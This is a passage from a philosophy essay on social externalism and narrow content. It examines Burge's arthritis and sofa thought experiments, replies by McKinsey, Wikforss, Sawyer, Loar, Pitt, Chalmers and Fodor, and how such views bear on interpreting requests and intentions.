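One of them treats Bert's belief like Hank's belief about the criminal. In a sense, Hank believes of the most wanted man in America that he is unremarkable, although Hank wouldn't put it that way. Philosophers call this a *de re* belief, one that is about a thing regardless of how the believer thinks of it. Perhaps Bert likewise believes, of the disease we call arthritis, that he has it in his thigh. The word "arthritis" would then identify the disease his belief is about without describing how he thinks of it. Burge replied that the word occurs obliquely in the report and does describe Bert's point of view, because Bert thinks of the condition in his thigh *that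 it is arthritis*.

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, defends the *de re* description. He finds these replies weak because the two sides disagree about whether the word occurs obliquely, and because we can say of the condition in Bert's thigh and of arthritis that Bert thinks they are the same. McKinsey adds that it would be absurd for Bert to believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh, and on the *de re* description he doesn't believe this.

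McKinsey seems right that Burge's remark about oblique occurrence can't settle the matter. But Bert still has to pick out arthritis somehow, and on McKinsey's account he can do so as "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'". Ernie can use the same description, but it would pick out a wider class of ailments because his doctors use the word differently. If both men intend to have whatever doctors mean by "arthritis" treated, they may be thinking in the same way, but different treatments would fulfil their intentions. So McKinsey can hold that the way Bert thinks depends only on Bert, but what would fulfil his intention still depends on doctors' usage.

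Another proposal is that Bert understands "arthritis" too poorly to have any definite belief about it. Burge denied this. Someone can be ignorant of exactly what a notion covers without the notion itself being vague. The doctor tells Bert flatly that he is wrong, and Bert accepts this, which would be odd if he hadn't believed anything definite. The proposal would also apply to the many patients who are wrong about exactly what the name of their disease covers, and it would be strange to conclude that none of them has any definite beliefs about the disease.

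Burge could agree that Bert has a false belief about the English word "arthritis", namely that it applies to what is wrong with his thigh. But he denied that this belief can replace Bert's belief about the disease. Bert is worried about his leg, which is why he went to a doctor, and people don't usually think about the word "arthritis" when they think about arthritis. *Other Bodies* makes a similar point about "water", whose meaning, as far as Burge can see, involves no reference to the word "water". Treating the mistake as only about a word works better for some intentions than for others. If Bert had looked up "arthritis" to settle a bet about how to use it, his intention would have been about a word.

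The remaining proposal, which has attracted the most support, is that Bert has a different concept.

### Tharthritis

Philosophers call the rival concept *tharthritis*, and it covers ailments of the thigh as well as inflammation of the joints. According to this proposal, Bert never had the concept of arthritis, and both he and Ernie believed, correctly, that they had tharthritis in the thigh. They had the same belief, but Bert's community used his word for something else. Both men also intended to have their tharthritis treated, and a doctor who looked only at their joints would have only partly fulfilled that intention in either community.

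According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have argued for something like this. Kent Bach argued that if someone like Bert infers from a pain in his thigh that his arthritis is spreading, that is evidence that he has "some notion other than arthritis". Tim Crane argued that Bert's and Ernie's thoughts have the same contents because the two are disposed to behave in all the same ways.

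But Bert and Ernie are both disposed to believe their doctors. When Bert's doctor says that arthritis occurs only in joints, Bert gives up his belief. If it had been a true belief about tharthritis, he would have had no reason to give it up and could have learned another word for his condition. Ernie would also have given up his belief if his doctor had said the same thing, but no competent doctor in his community would say it. So the same dispositions can lead the two men to different conclusions, because they defer to different people. Crane's argument works only if what someone thinks depends only on their dispositions, and a social externalist has no reason to grant that.

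Bach's argument is harder to dismiss, because Bert's idea of his illness differs from his doctor's. Burge conceded this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that someone who incompletely understands a content "has some other content that more or less captures his understanding". So Bert may have a tharthritis-like content. If so, the encyclopedia concludes, there is little reason to insist that he also has arthritis thoughts.

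That seems too quick, because the two contents explain different things. Bert's own idea of the disease explains why a pain in the thigh made him think of arthritis, while the ordinary concept explains why he was wrong and how he and his doctor could disagree about the same disease. In later work that Buckley discusses, Burge distinguished the concept someone expresses with a word from the explication they would give of it on reflection. People can therefore think with a concept even if they explain it badly. Bert's explication might be "a painful disease of the joints and limbs", and his doctor's would be different, but both would use the word to express the concept of arthritis.

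Gabriel Segal, another defender of the rival concept, challenges this separation with an argument that Buckley reconstructs as follows. "Arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" mean the same, so an expert who knows this expresses a single concept with both. Bert would say that he has arthritis in his thigh but not an inflammation of the joints there. He is rational, and a rational person who reflects doesn't accept and reject the same thing, so he must have two concepts. But if he is competent with both expressions and defers to the experts, Burge's view seems to imply that he has only one. Burge had already denied that synonyms are interchangeable in reports of belief, so Segal has another version in which someone thinks that "coffee" has two meanings, one for something that always comes from exotic countries and one for something that doesn't. This person apparently has two concepts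 of coffee where the experts have one.

The argument assumes that a rational person can always tell, by reflecting, whether two of their thoughts contradict each other. The philosopher Joseph Owens drew the opposite conclusion from the same conflict. He thought it nearly undeniable that people who sincerely agree with a sentence they understand believe what it says, and concluded that we can't always detect our own contradictions by reflection. Buckley suggests that each side is right about something different. Reflection can show Bert that his explications of "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" differ, but not whether the words express the same concept. This seems reasonable, though it means that Bert can contradict himself without being irrational, which some philosophers won't accept.

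It also leaves a practical question about intentions. If Bert has both the standard concept and his own idea of the disease, which of them says what would fulfil his intention to have his arthritis treated? A social externalist will say the standard concept. But Bert's own idea says what he expects to happen at the clinic, and if he comes home with his wrists bandaged and his thigh untouched, he will feel that something has gone wrong unless somebody has explained it to him. (Which of the two contents is better for predicting what he will do is a separate dispute.)

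### How much understanding is enough

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge never made clear how much Bert has to understand about arthritis to have thoughts about it. Bert is an easy case because he knows so much about arthritis. Someone who thinks arthritis is a kind of tree is at the other extreme, as is a beginner who repeats a sentence about tigers without understanding any of it. Somewhere between these extremes, a person understands too little to have the thoughts the words normally express, and has either different thoughts or none.

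Sawyer's partial guide is that someone who can tell some but not all of the things that fall under a concept from those that don't typically has a partial grasp of it. For example, someone who uses "sofa" for both sofas and overstuffed armchairs has an incomplete grasp of the concept of a sofa. Bert has a partial grasp of arthritis by this standard, because he is right about his wrists and ankles. Martin would do badly because he can't tell any elm from a beech, yet Putnam thought that someone like him could still use "elm" to talk about elms. It may be unreasonable to expect a fixed threshold, since few ordinary concepts have one. But if a request depends on other people's usage only when the speaker understands enough, it will sometimes be unclear whether to follow the community's usage or the speaker's.

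Åsa Maria Wikforss argued that Bert may understand the concept completely, since doctors can be wrong about arthritis. Ernie's community might even be our own in the future, after researchers have discovered that arthritis can affect ligaments as well as joints. The two communities would then have different theories of one disease, and Bert and Ernie would be thinking about the same thing. Sawyer replies that this confuses what Bert's neighbors can know with what is true in the story. They may not be able to rule out that arthritis spreads to thighs, but Burge stipulated that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints, as he is free to do in his own thought experiment. This reply saves the thought experiment, but nobody can settle the matter by stipulation for real words, and it can be quite hard to tell whether two groups mean different things by a word or disagree about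 what it applies to.

### People who understand perfectly

Even if Burge is right about Bert, it doesn't follow that everyone's thoughts about arthritis depend on their community. McKinsey imagines Arthur, a doctor who studies diseases of the joints and understands arthritis perfectly. His language has no word for it. He arrived at the concept through his own research and is still deciding what to call the condition. So his belief that arthritis is painful can't depend on how the people around him use a word for it.

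McKinsey concludes that Burge's case shows at most that there are two ways to have a belief about arthritis. A person can understand the concept, as Arthur does, or can make up for not understanding it by belonging to a community that has a word for it, as Bert does. Only Bert's way requires other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a much stronger claim to Burge's later work, that nobody can have a thought about arthritis without being related to others who are in a better position to specify the disease. If that claim applies to everyone, Arthur is a counterexample, because nobody is in a better position than he is. Its article *Tyler Burge (1946—)* attributes a more cautious argument to Burge, which presupposes that Ernie has no alternative way of acquiring the concept. Arthur does have an alternative, so he is not a counterexample to this version.

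Burge tried to extend the result to people who understand a word properly, suggesting that the thought experiment could run in reverse. This time Bert correctly thinks that arthritis occurs only in joints. Ernie is the same on the inside, but his community also uses the word for other ailments, so he is the one who is surprised when his doctor tells him that he has "arthritis" in his thigh. Burge said that Ernie and his doctor wouldn't be using the notion of arthritis. If that is right, what someone thinks depends on other people's usage even when he understands the word properly.

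McKinsey finds this absurd. He imagines going to bed early on the night when rheumatologists vote to apply "arthritis" to every rheumatoid ailment. Everyone else hears the news on television and changes how they use the word. Surely, he argues, he doesn't wake up without the concept of arthritis.

McKinsey's concept surely wouldn't change as soon as the people around him began using the word differently, but an externalist needn't say that it would. Burge accepts that people's thoughts don't usually change at once when their surroundings do, and McKinsey has had years to acquire the old concept from people who used the word in the old way. Ernie, however, has lived since birth among people who use it differently. McKinsey's stronger point is that Ernie seems to have a perfectly good idea of a disease that occurs only in the joints, and may simply have the wrong word for it. It isn't clear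 why his neighbors' broader use of the word would mean he lacks that idea.

McKinsey also proposes that a belief doesn't depend on the community if the person would still have it even if the words they use to express it meant something else in their language. The same test works for intentions. If "arthritis" had meant something else, Bert would, on Burge's view, have intended to have something else treated, but he would still have intended to get rid of the pain in his leg. A rheumatologist who prescribes a drug for arthritis would still have intended to treat inflamed joints. If McKinsey is right, the community argument applies to what Bert asks of his doctor, but not to what she intends when she treats him.

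## The man who doubts that sofas are furniture

The arthritis case leaves open whether a person who understands a word perfectly could have thoughts that depend on nothing outside that person. Burge considered such people in *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986). His example is a man who understands the word "sofa" as well as anyone but has a strange theory about sofas. Burge didn't name him, but Pitt calls him Andy in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*.

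Andy has learned the usual truisms about sofas and can reliably tell which things are sofas. He knows that people define them as furniture. But some misleading evidence convinces him that sofas are works of art or religious objects, and that everyone else is wrong about what they are for. He is willing to test this in reasonable ways. He might check whether sofas usually hold up when people sit on them. We can suppose that they do and Andy then admits he was wrong.

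The thought experiment then adds a twin who has the same bodily history as Andy and says the same words, but lives in a world without sofas. The things that look like sofas there are works of art or religious objects, and most of them would collapse under a person's weight. This is common knowledge in the twin's world, where "sofa" is the ordinary word for these things, which Sawyer calls safos. The twin wrongly assumes that most people take safos for furniture, and he begins to suspect that they aren't. His suspicion is correct, but he is wrong about what other people think. Andy knows what other people think of sofas and is wrong about the sofas themselves. Burge concludes that the two men have different thoughts, although they are identical on the inside.

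### Andy's mistake and Bert's

Bert, the patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh, applied "arthritis" to something it doesn't cover. Andy could point out the sofas in a furniture shop without a mistake. Burge said that such a man may be "a sophisticate", and that his case involves "nonstandard theory" where Bert's involves incomplete understanding. Sawyer explains the difference by separating the ability to apply a concept from the ability to say what the things it applies to are. Bert has only part of the first ability, while Andy has all of it but gives a wrong account of what sofas are.

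Bert and Andy would also need different kinds of correction. A dictionary would have been enough for Bert, but Andy already knows the definition and needs to see people sitting on sofas.

Burge thought the example would work for any notion that applies to physical objects, events, stuffs or properties, since someone could have an unusual theory about any of them. If he was right, experts' thoughts can depend on their surroundings too.

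Some philosophers doubt that a rational person could believe what Andy supposedly believes. Rattan (2010) describes the general problem in *Intellect and Concept*. We can easily see how someone could doubt that water is H2O, but doubting a truth that belongs to the concept itself seems to require grasping the concept while also showing that one doesn't. Pitt raises a version of this problem against Burge. He argues that "sofas are not furniture" is incoherent by our standards, and that charity forbids us to attribute incoherent beliefs to people when we can interpret them differently.

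A better interpretation of Andy is hard to find, though. He points at the same things as everyone else when he says "sofa", and he knows he is contradicting them. He also proposes a test, which would make little sense if his belief were like "some bachelors are married". His belief is incoherent only if the accepted definition of a sofa couldn't turn out to be false, and Burge argued that it could.

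### How speakers settle on a definition

Burge's example of a definition is that sofas are upholstered pieces of furniture for two or more people to sit on. He thought that competent speakers reach such definitions by reflecting on clear examples. Suppose some furniture makers and dictionary writers try to define "sofa". One suggests "an upholstered seat with a back". Someone objects that this covers armchairs, so they add that it must seat at least two people. They compare each proposal with things they all call sofas, and those less sure of the word defer to the others. When the most competent speakers agree on a description, it gives the meaning of the word.

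Such discussions rarely take place. Burge claims that a word's meaning has to fit the way the most competent speakers use it, and that the descriptions they would give of its meaning must be at least roughly right. Sawyer (2018) makes this more precise in *The Importance of Concepts*. On her account, a word's meaning at a given time is the description that the community would settle on after full discussion, using only the information and theories that its most competent speakers accept at that time. Without this restriction, the description could rely on knowledge that nobody has yet.

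But these speakers are trying to describe particular things, and they can all be wrong about what those things are like. Sawyer asks us to suppose that people once defined whales as huge, hairless fish that breathed through a blowhole. No whale fits this definition, because whales aren't fish. If the word had applied only to things that fitted the definition, people who used it would probably have been talking about nothing. It is much more natural to say that they were talking about whales and had a false belief about them. Sawyer explains this by distinguishing the word's meaning, which changed when people revised the definition, from the concept it expresses, which was about whales all along.

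Some new definitions give a word a new meaning rather than correct the old definition. "Meat" once meant food in general, including apples and bread. People began to use the word for something else; they didn't discover that apples weren't meat. Sawyer admits that the line between the two kinds of change is vague, and it may be hard to tell at the time which is happening.

### Surroundings without a majority vote

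Andy's thoughts are about sofas even though he rejects the majority view and the dictionary definition. The best explanation is that sofas are the things he has been looking at, pointing to and talking about all his life. What he thinks about can therefore depend on his surroundings without depending on whether he agrees with the people around him or whether they are right. Burge wrote that even where social practices are deeply involved in determining what someone thinks, "they are often not the final arbiter", because the agreement behind a definition is open to challenge.

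Sorgiovanni (2019), in *Wittgensteinian content-externalism*, concludes that the case supports physical externalism but not social externalism, because the difference between the two men ultimately comes from one living among sofas and the other among safos. Sawyer accepts the label "broad physical externalism", which she calls broad because the relevant differences include the objects' history and how each community uses them. Other people still matter on this view, since sofas are what they are partly because people make them to sit on. But the community argument begins from a claim about how people use words, not about what they do with furniture.

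The case therefore supports that first premise less than it might seem. It suggests that even people who understand their words perfectly have thoughts that depend on something outside them, but not that this something is other people's usage. It also suggests that a perfect record of a community's definitions wouldn't be enough to represent what its members think about. Someone who had learned every definition of "whale" that earlier English speakers would have given would have learned that whales were fish.

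### Following an instruction from Andy

Suppose Andy inherits a house and tells a moving company to put the sofas in storage and leave everything else. The house contains two sofas, a small altar and some paintings. The movers should clearly take the two sofas. If they replaced "sofas" with Andy's own account of what sofas are, they might take the altar and the paintings. His theory may explain why he adds that nobody should sit on the sofas, but the movers can follow that instruction without accepting the theory.

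In this example the accepted definition is true, so the movers could also succeed by following it. When the accepted definition is false, following it can fail. Suppose that everyone defines whales as fish, and a naturalist who suspects that they are mammals asks an assistant to record every whale that enters the bay. If the assistant recorded only animals that really fitted the accepted definition, he would record nothing, because no whale is a fish. But the instruction is to record whales, and the assistant can do that while still believing that they are fish.

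This works because the two of them would pick out the same animals. Interpretation gets harder if a person's theory changes which things they apply the word to. If Andy started calling padded kneelers sofas because people pray on them, the movers would have to ask whether he wanted those in storage too. Sawyer thinks the definition of "consent", like that of "whale", has changed while the word's subject has stayed the same. But someone who rejects the current definition of consent probably disagrees with other people about particular cases, so an instruction containing the word could be much harder to follow than Andy's.

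### One disease or two?

Wikforss's 2001 objection to the arthritis case also relies on the possibility of false definitions. She argued that Bert's community and Ernie's may just have different theories of one disease. She thought internalists had been choosing between two bad options. They could say that thoughts have an inner content that doesn't determine what they are about, or they could give Bert a private concept of arthritis. If every disagreement about arthritis gave people different concepts, no two people could disagree about the same disease. She instead accepted that Bert has the ordinary concept and is mistaken, but denied that Ernie has a different one.

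Wikforss suggests how this could be true in an earlier conference paper, *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*. Perhaps doctors in Ernie's community have discovered that the joint inflammation called arthritis is caused by a virus that also inflames the ligaments. If she is right, Bert and Ernie intend to have the same disease treated, and whether this includes treating a thigh depends on the facts about the disease, not on their community.

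On this view, Bert has the ordinary concept because most of what he says about arthritis is true, and his reliance on experts is irrelevant. Wikforss would reinterpret a person's words only if their usage was wildly different from everyone else's, as in Burge's example of someone who thinks that an orangutan is a fruit drink.

Sawyer replied, about arthritis, that Burge is free to stipulate what the word correctly applies to. But Wikforss had already questioned this move in the conference paper. She argued that Burge was talking about ordinary English and appealing to our intuitions about it, so he couldn't also treat the example as if it were in a language he had made up.

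This weakens the reply somewhat but doesn't defeat it. Externalism requires only one possible pair of people who are identical on the inside and think different things, and an invented language could supply them. We would still have to judge that someone who half understood a word of that language could think with the concept it expressed. That judgment rests on how we describe people's thoughts generally, so it doesn't require the medical facts about arthritis to be as Burge supposed. The stipulation can't show how many real words work this way.

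Some mistakes are surely about what a word means. Pitt quotes Burge's remark that he used to believe a fortnight was ten days. No discovery about fortnights could have proved him right. If he had promised to return a book in a fortnight, he would have had fourteen days. People who used "fortnight" for ten days wouldn't have had a rival theory of the fortnight. Wikforss could say that Burge had a different concept and was using the wrong word for it. But his mistake was small, and she wanted to reserve that explanation for larger mistakes, like the one about orangutans.

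"Arthritis" may be more like "fortnight" than her virus example suggests. A review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes arthritis as an odd assortment of diseases that share only their symptoms and are grouped by an explicit definition. If so, a virus that inflamed both joints and ligaments would cause arthritis and another condition. Doctors could decide to call both conditions arthritis, but this would be more like the change in "meat" than the change in "whale".

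Sawyer's other reply is that Wikforss's objection works only if the two communities have different theories about the same thing. There are no sofas where Andy's twin lives, so the two communities' theories are about different things. This reply doesn't need Burge's stipulation about "arthritis". It also doesn't matter whether our own definition of a sofa is true, because both halves of the story could take place in imaginary worlds.

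This reply assumes that safos aren't sofas. Wikforss challenged that assumption in 2004, as Angelova-Elchinova (2023) reports in *Perfect Thinkers, Perfect Speakers and Internalism about Thought Content*. Sawyer had appealed to the principle that concepts differ if they refer to different things. But if every sofa in some possible world were made of leather, "sofa" would apply to a different set of things there and still express the same concept. The principle helps Sawyer only if our word "sofa" doesn't apply to safos at all, which the principle can't establish. Wikforss thought that establishing this might commit externalists to incomplete understanding after all.

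She seems right that the principle isn't enough. But there is a fairly ordinary reason to deny that safos are sofas. Nobody made them to sit on, and most would collapse if anyone tried. Andy's doubts don't undermine this. People once had reasonable grounds for thinking that water was an element, but it doesn't follow that an element on some other planet would be water. Similarly, Andy can reasonably wonder whether sofas are religious objects, but it doesn't follow that a religious object of the same shape would be a sofa.

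Angelova-Elchinova grants that externalism depends on incomplete understanding, because she thinks the alternative is worse. If people had to understand a concept completely to have it, they would have to apply their words without ever making a mistake. Her example is Martha, a ten-year-old who swims with dolphins, feeds them, knows a great deal about them, and says that they are her favorite fish. Martha surely has the concept of a dolphin. But this may not trouble Wikforss much, since most of what Martha says about dolphins is true. On the account in the conference paper, Martha has the ordinary concept and is wrong about what kind of animal a dolphin is.

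## Paul and the cats: what a person thinks and how we report it

Martha, the girl who thinks dolphins are fish, and a marine biologist can both believe that dolphins are clever. We report their beliefs in the same words, although they have quite different ideas of what a dolphin is. In *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988), the philosopher Brian Loar argued that such reports can leave out how the believer thinks about the subject, and concluded that a belief can have two kinds of content.

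Loar, as Pitt describes it, gives the example of a man called Paul who wrongly thinks people use "cat" for two different kinds of animal. Paul has a separate conception of each kind, and nobody else knows this. Suppose he thinks one kind has a tail and the other doesn't. His friends, who use the word in the ordinary way, may hear him say "cats have tails" one day and "cats don't have tails" another. If they report both beliefs, they make him sound irrational. Loar thought he wasn't, because the two beliefs play separate roles in Paul's thinking and he never puts them together.

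Egan recounts another example in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991). Paul, an English speaker, believes he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite". He doesn't realize that this is the French word for arthritis and, being a bit of a hypochondriac, he decides that he has that too. In English, we can report both beliefs only by saying that Paul believes he has arthritis in his ankles. But Paul also believes, in English, that he should take aspirin if he has arthritis in his ankles, so his English belief about his ankles leads him to get aspirin, while his French one wouldn't.

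Conversely, Loar thought that beliefs that explain behavior in the same way can require different reports. Suppose we find a diary with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We don't know whether its author lived on Earth or Twin Earth, so we don't know whether she had any beliefs about water. But we still understand why she stayed on the shore.

Loar called what the reports capture *social content*, because it depends on what the words mean in the community. *Psychological content* is how the person conceives of things, and it shows in how a belief interacts with the person's other beliefs, perceptions and actions. Loar held that only psychological content explains behavior. If he is right, Burge's argument about Bert, the patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh, could be correct about what we report but not about what makes Bert go to the doctor.

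### Pierre's two names for London

A puzzle Saul Kripke published in 1979 supports Loar's distinction. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about the famous city of Londres and comes to think it is pretty. Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, where none of his neighbors speak French, and he learns English by talking to them. He decides that London is not pretty, but he never realizes that London is Londres, so he still says "Londres est jolie".

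Pierre seems to believe both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. But he may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Logic alone would not show him his mistake, because he lacks a geographical fact.

Kripke left the puzzle unsolved. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepted that both reports are true and that Pierre is consistent, and concluded that the reports don't specify exactly what Pierre believes. He imagined a world in which the English have beautified Bristol and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and everything they say about its beauty is true. London has decayed into slums, and Pierre ends up there. If somebody convinced Pierre that he lived in this world, he might be surprised to have been right about everything, but nothing else about it would surprise him. So the world could be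 just as Pierre takes it to be even if London were ugly.

Lewis concluded that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" describes more than what is going on inside Pierre. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker agreed that we must distinguish the world according to Pierre from what our sentences about him mean, but he denied that the world according to Pierre is purely internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* quotes his remark that belief states are no "less causally and socially infected" than the language in which we report them.

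Stalnaker's warning seems fair. Pierre's two ideas of London differ, but it doesn't follow that either is independent of other people. Lewis had kept his example simple by using the word "pretty" and deliberately avoiding what he called semi-technical words, such as "elm", "water" and "arthritis", which people use without fully mastering them. Those words matter most for social externalism.

### Can one belief have two contents?

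Pitt thinks that Loar should have kept psychological content and dropped the other kind. In Pitt's version of the story, Paul believes that some of the animals people call cats are giant salamanders that mimic cats, and that his neighbor has one. His aunt Lydia overhears him muttering that "that cat" is stalking crickets again, and she reports that Paul believes that a cat is stalking crickets next door. If her report is literally true, Paul believes that a feline mammal is there. As Paul sees it, though, he believes that a feline amphibian is there, and he knows that nothing can be both a mammal and an amphibian.

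On Loar's account, Paul has one belief with two contradictory contents, rather than two beliefs that he keeps apart. Pitt finds this implausible and adds that such beliefs would be very common, because people's private ideas often differ from the standard meanings of their words.

The problem looks even worse if we ask whether Paul's belief is true. Suppose the animal is an ordinary cat. Then the belief is true going by its social content and false going by its psychological content. Loar could perhaps accept that a belief is true or false only relative to one of its contents. But most people would say more simply that Paul is right that there is a cat next door and wrong about what kind of animal it is. On that view, he has two beliefs with one content each.

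The philosopher Heck suggests another way to avoid the contradiction. Heck argues that there is no general reason to think a report of a belief can be true only if its "that" clause has the same content as the belief. Lydia's report could then be true even though Paul's belief is about an amphibian. But this also removes the reason for saying that Paul's belief has a social content. Burge couldn't accept it, because he argues from the truth of our reports to what people believe.

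Pitt instead denies that such reports are strictly true. He imagines Marge, who says that you can tell the quality of a diamond by how many faucets it has. She stands by the word when someone questions it, so it isn't a slip of the tongue. We would naturally report that Marge believes that good diamonds have many faucets. But on reflection, Pitt says, we don't think she believes this, because she was thinking of facets and had the wrong word for them. A report about Bert's beliefs could likewise be natural but false.

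It can, but Marge and Bert would react differently to being corrected. If someone told Marge that faucets are taps, she would presumably say she had meant facets, and she would keep her belief about diamonds, whereas Bert gave up his belief. So Marge's case shows that we shouldn't take every natural report literally, but it doesn't show that the one about Bert is false. Also, if she asked a jeweler for a stone with lots of faucets, it would be easy to see what she wanted.

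### Narrow content as a function

Psychological content is one version of narrow content, which is the content that internal duplicates share. Loar described psychological content by its role in a person's thinking. Stephen White in 1982 and Jerry Fodor in 1987 proposed a more abstract definition of narrow content, based on what it does.

Bert and Ernie, the man Bert would have been in a different community, have something in common. In Bert's community it gives a man thoughts about arthritis, and in Ernie's it gives him thoughts about a wider class of ailments. A rule that gives one definite output for each input is a function, so we can write

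*f*(community) = extension

For the word "arthritis" as these two men understand it, the function gives

*f*(Bert's community) = inflammations of the joints

*f*(Ernie's community) = inflammations of the joints, plus various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the thigh

The function *f*, which is the narrow content, is the same for both men. They think about different things because their communities differ. This version simplifies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more general definition, in which the input also includes the person's physical surroundings and history, and the output is a complete wide content. The history matters because the relevant environment is mainly the one where the person acquired the word.

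The formula makes some of the disagreements about Bert easier to state. If Tim Crane is right that both men have the concept of tharthritis, *f* gives the same wide extension for both communities. McKinsey's Arthur, the doctor who worked out the concept of arthritis for himself, also has a function that gives the same extension for every community, but that extension is inflammations of the joints. The social externalist claims that for some people, like Bert, changing the community changes the extension.

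We can also compute the function for Pierre if we let the input include more than a community. In the real world, his "Londres" function and his "London" function both give London. In the world Lewis imagined, the "Londres" function gives Bristol and the "London" function still gives London. Because the two functions differ, Pierre can believe that Londres is pretty and London isn't without being irrational. Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, says that any good account of narrow content must be able to draw such distinctions and explain the behavior of twins.

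Davies also requires that we be able to say what the narrow content is, which is difficult if it is a function. We can't express what Bert and Ernie share by using the English word "arthritis", because that word already has the extension it has in Bert's community. Stich, in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, quotes Fodor's admission that the function account was, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content. A function also isn't true or false by itself, so if we know only that a man has the thought that Bert and Ernie share, we can't tell whether he is right about his thigh.

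It is also unclear which communities may serve as inputs. Suppose that in some community "arthritis" is the name of a tree. If we keep only the sound of the word fixed, *f* should give trees as the answer there, and Bert's fear about his leg would have the same narrow content as a thought about trees. If we allow only communities where the word means what it means in Bert's, we leave out Ernie's. We could allow exactly those communities where the word would have the same *narrow* content for Bert, but that is circular, since narrow content is what we were trying to define. Ned Block and Stalnaker raised this problem for a related account, and it doesn't have an easy solution. Perhaps we should include only communities in which someone with Bert's beliefs would count as half understanding the word. This is vague, but no vaguer than the question of how much Bert has to understand about arthritis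 to have thoughts about it.

### Two ways of supposing

David Chalmers argues in *The Components of Content* that narrow content does have truth conditions of its own. He divides the content of a thought into two components, which he calls epistemic and subjunctive content. We can see the difference by putting two sentences to Bert before he sees his doctor:

- If doctors *do* use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in my thigh, then I have arthritis in my thigh.
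- If doctors *had used* "arthritis" for ailments like the one in my thigh, then I would have had arthritis in my thigh.

Bert should accept the sentence with "do", because he leaves it to doctors to say what arthritis is. He should reject the one with "had used", because renaming a disease doesn't change which disease someone has. Epistemic content concerns what we should conclude if the world really is a certain way, while subjunctive content concerns what would have been the case if the world had been different.

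In his *Reply to Schiffer's "Mental Content and Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics"*, Chalmers applies this to people like Bert. He says that in any situation we consider, Bert's concept roughly picks out whatever "arthritis" refers to in the community around him. Chalmers thinks Bert and his twin Ernie plausibly share this epistemic content. Their shared thought is then false for Bert and true for Ernie, because "arthritis" refers to different things in their communities.

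This resembles the suggestion, which Burge rejected, that Bert is really thinking about the word "arthritis". But Chalmers doesn't need to say that Bert has the word in mind. The epistemic content depends on how Bert ought to revise his judgments if he learned how people around him use the word, and he may never have thought about this. However, the account requires a way to describe each situation without words whose meaning Bert defers to others about, since that meaning would already depend on a community. Several critics doubt that there are enough other words to do this.

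The most sustained attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of Mirror Man, whose left brain hemisphere exactly mirrors his right. He has two thoughts at once, one in each hemisphere, and would express both as "Kit is human". One refers to a person on his left, and the other to a wax replica on his right. The thoughts are exactly alike internally, so they must have the same narrow content, yet one is true and the other false. Specifying who is thinking, when, or in what world doesn't help, since these are the same for both.

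Some philosophers reply that the two halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers. Chalmers suggests that content could depend on which particular thought it belongs to. Exact duplicates then wouldn't have to share all their contents, but he thinks the view would still be "internalist enough to be interesting". Mirror Man makes it harder to give a complete theory of narrow content, but he is less of a problem for the comparison between Bert and Ernie, who each have only one thought about their thigh.

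### Do Bert and Ernie do the same thing?

Fodor thought psychology needed narrow content to explain what people do. We act on our beliefs and desires, so their content should help explain our actions. But a thing's power to cause effects seems to depend only on the thing itself. An astronaut who easily lifts a hundred kilograms on the Moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift them on Earth. To compare their strength, we have to put them in the same place. Likewise, if we put Ernie in Bert's clinic, he would do whatever Bert does. Fodor concluded that they must share the content that explains their behavior. Colin McGinn also held that the explanatory part of content is internal.

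Fodor thought it would be a mistake to distinguish Bert's state of mind from Ernie's because of how their neighbors talk. He compared it to calling every particle in the universe an H-particle when his dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. He could then change every particle from one kind to the other by turning over the dime, but physicists would be foolish to use this distinction, since it makes no difference to what any particle can do.

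Burge replied that Fodor had confused what causes a state with how we classify it. The outside world can affect Bert only by affecting his body, but scientists often classify things by their relations to other things. A heart is a different kind of organ from one whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could replace one with the other. Egan adds that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. Baker argues that Fodor's reasoning either fails to exclude wide content or excludes every relational property. Fodor later accepted that some relational properties, such as being a planet, affect what a thing can do, but tried to show that wide content wasn't one of them. By 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

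Externalists can also deny that the twins behave alike. Bert asks his doctor to treat arthritis, while Ernie asks his to treat something else. Explaining why Bert's lips moved doesn't fully explain why he asked for *arthritis* treatment. Christopher Peacocke and Timothy Williamson have argued along these lines that states involving a person's surroundings can explain actions described by their relation to those surroundings.

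Egan thinks that neither side has proved its case. She imagines a company that makes answering machines for single people, with the message "I love you. Please leave a message." It sells an identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel, where callers hear "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines are identical inside and make the same sounds, but they give different messages because of where they are. So Fodor was wrong to think that if the twins behave differently, their brains must differ. But their different behavior doesn't prove that their minds differ either, because their surroundings might explain it.

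Egan thinks the answer depends on what a psychological theory is for. David Marr's theory of vision describes the mechanisms by which we recover three-dimensional shapes from flat images. Those mechanisms would compute the same functions in a different environment, so she thinks such a theory can classify internal states without mentioning the environment. A social psychologist who wants to explain how people behave in a particular environment probably can't leave it out. This seems right, and it suggests that the kind of content we need depends on what we want to know about an intention.

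### Predicting what someone will do and fulfilling what they intend

Pierre's puzzle works for intentions as well as beliefs. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, imagines that he reads two books about London, one in French that is mainly about Kensington and one in English that is mainly about Hackney. He could come away intending to visit London and also intending not to. He would then accept a train ticket marked "Londres" but refuse one marked "London". To predict this, we need to know that he has two conceptions of the city. But if he travels to London, he carries out one intention and violates the other, whichever ticket he used.

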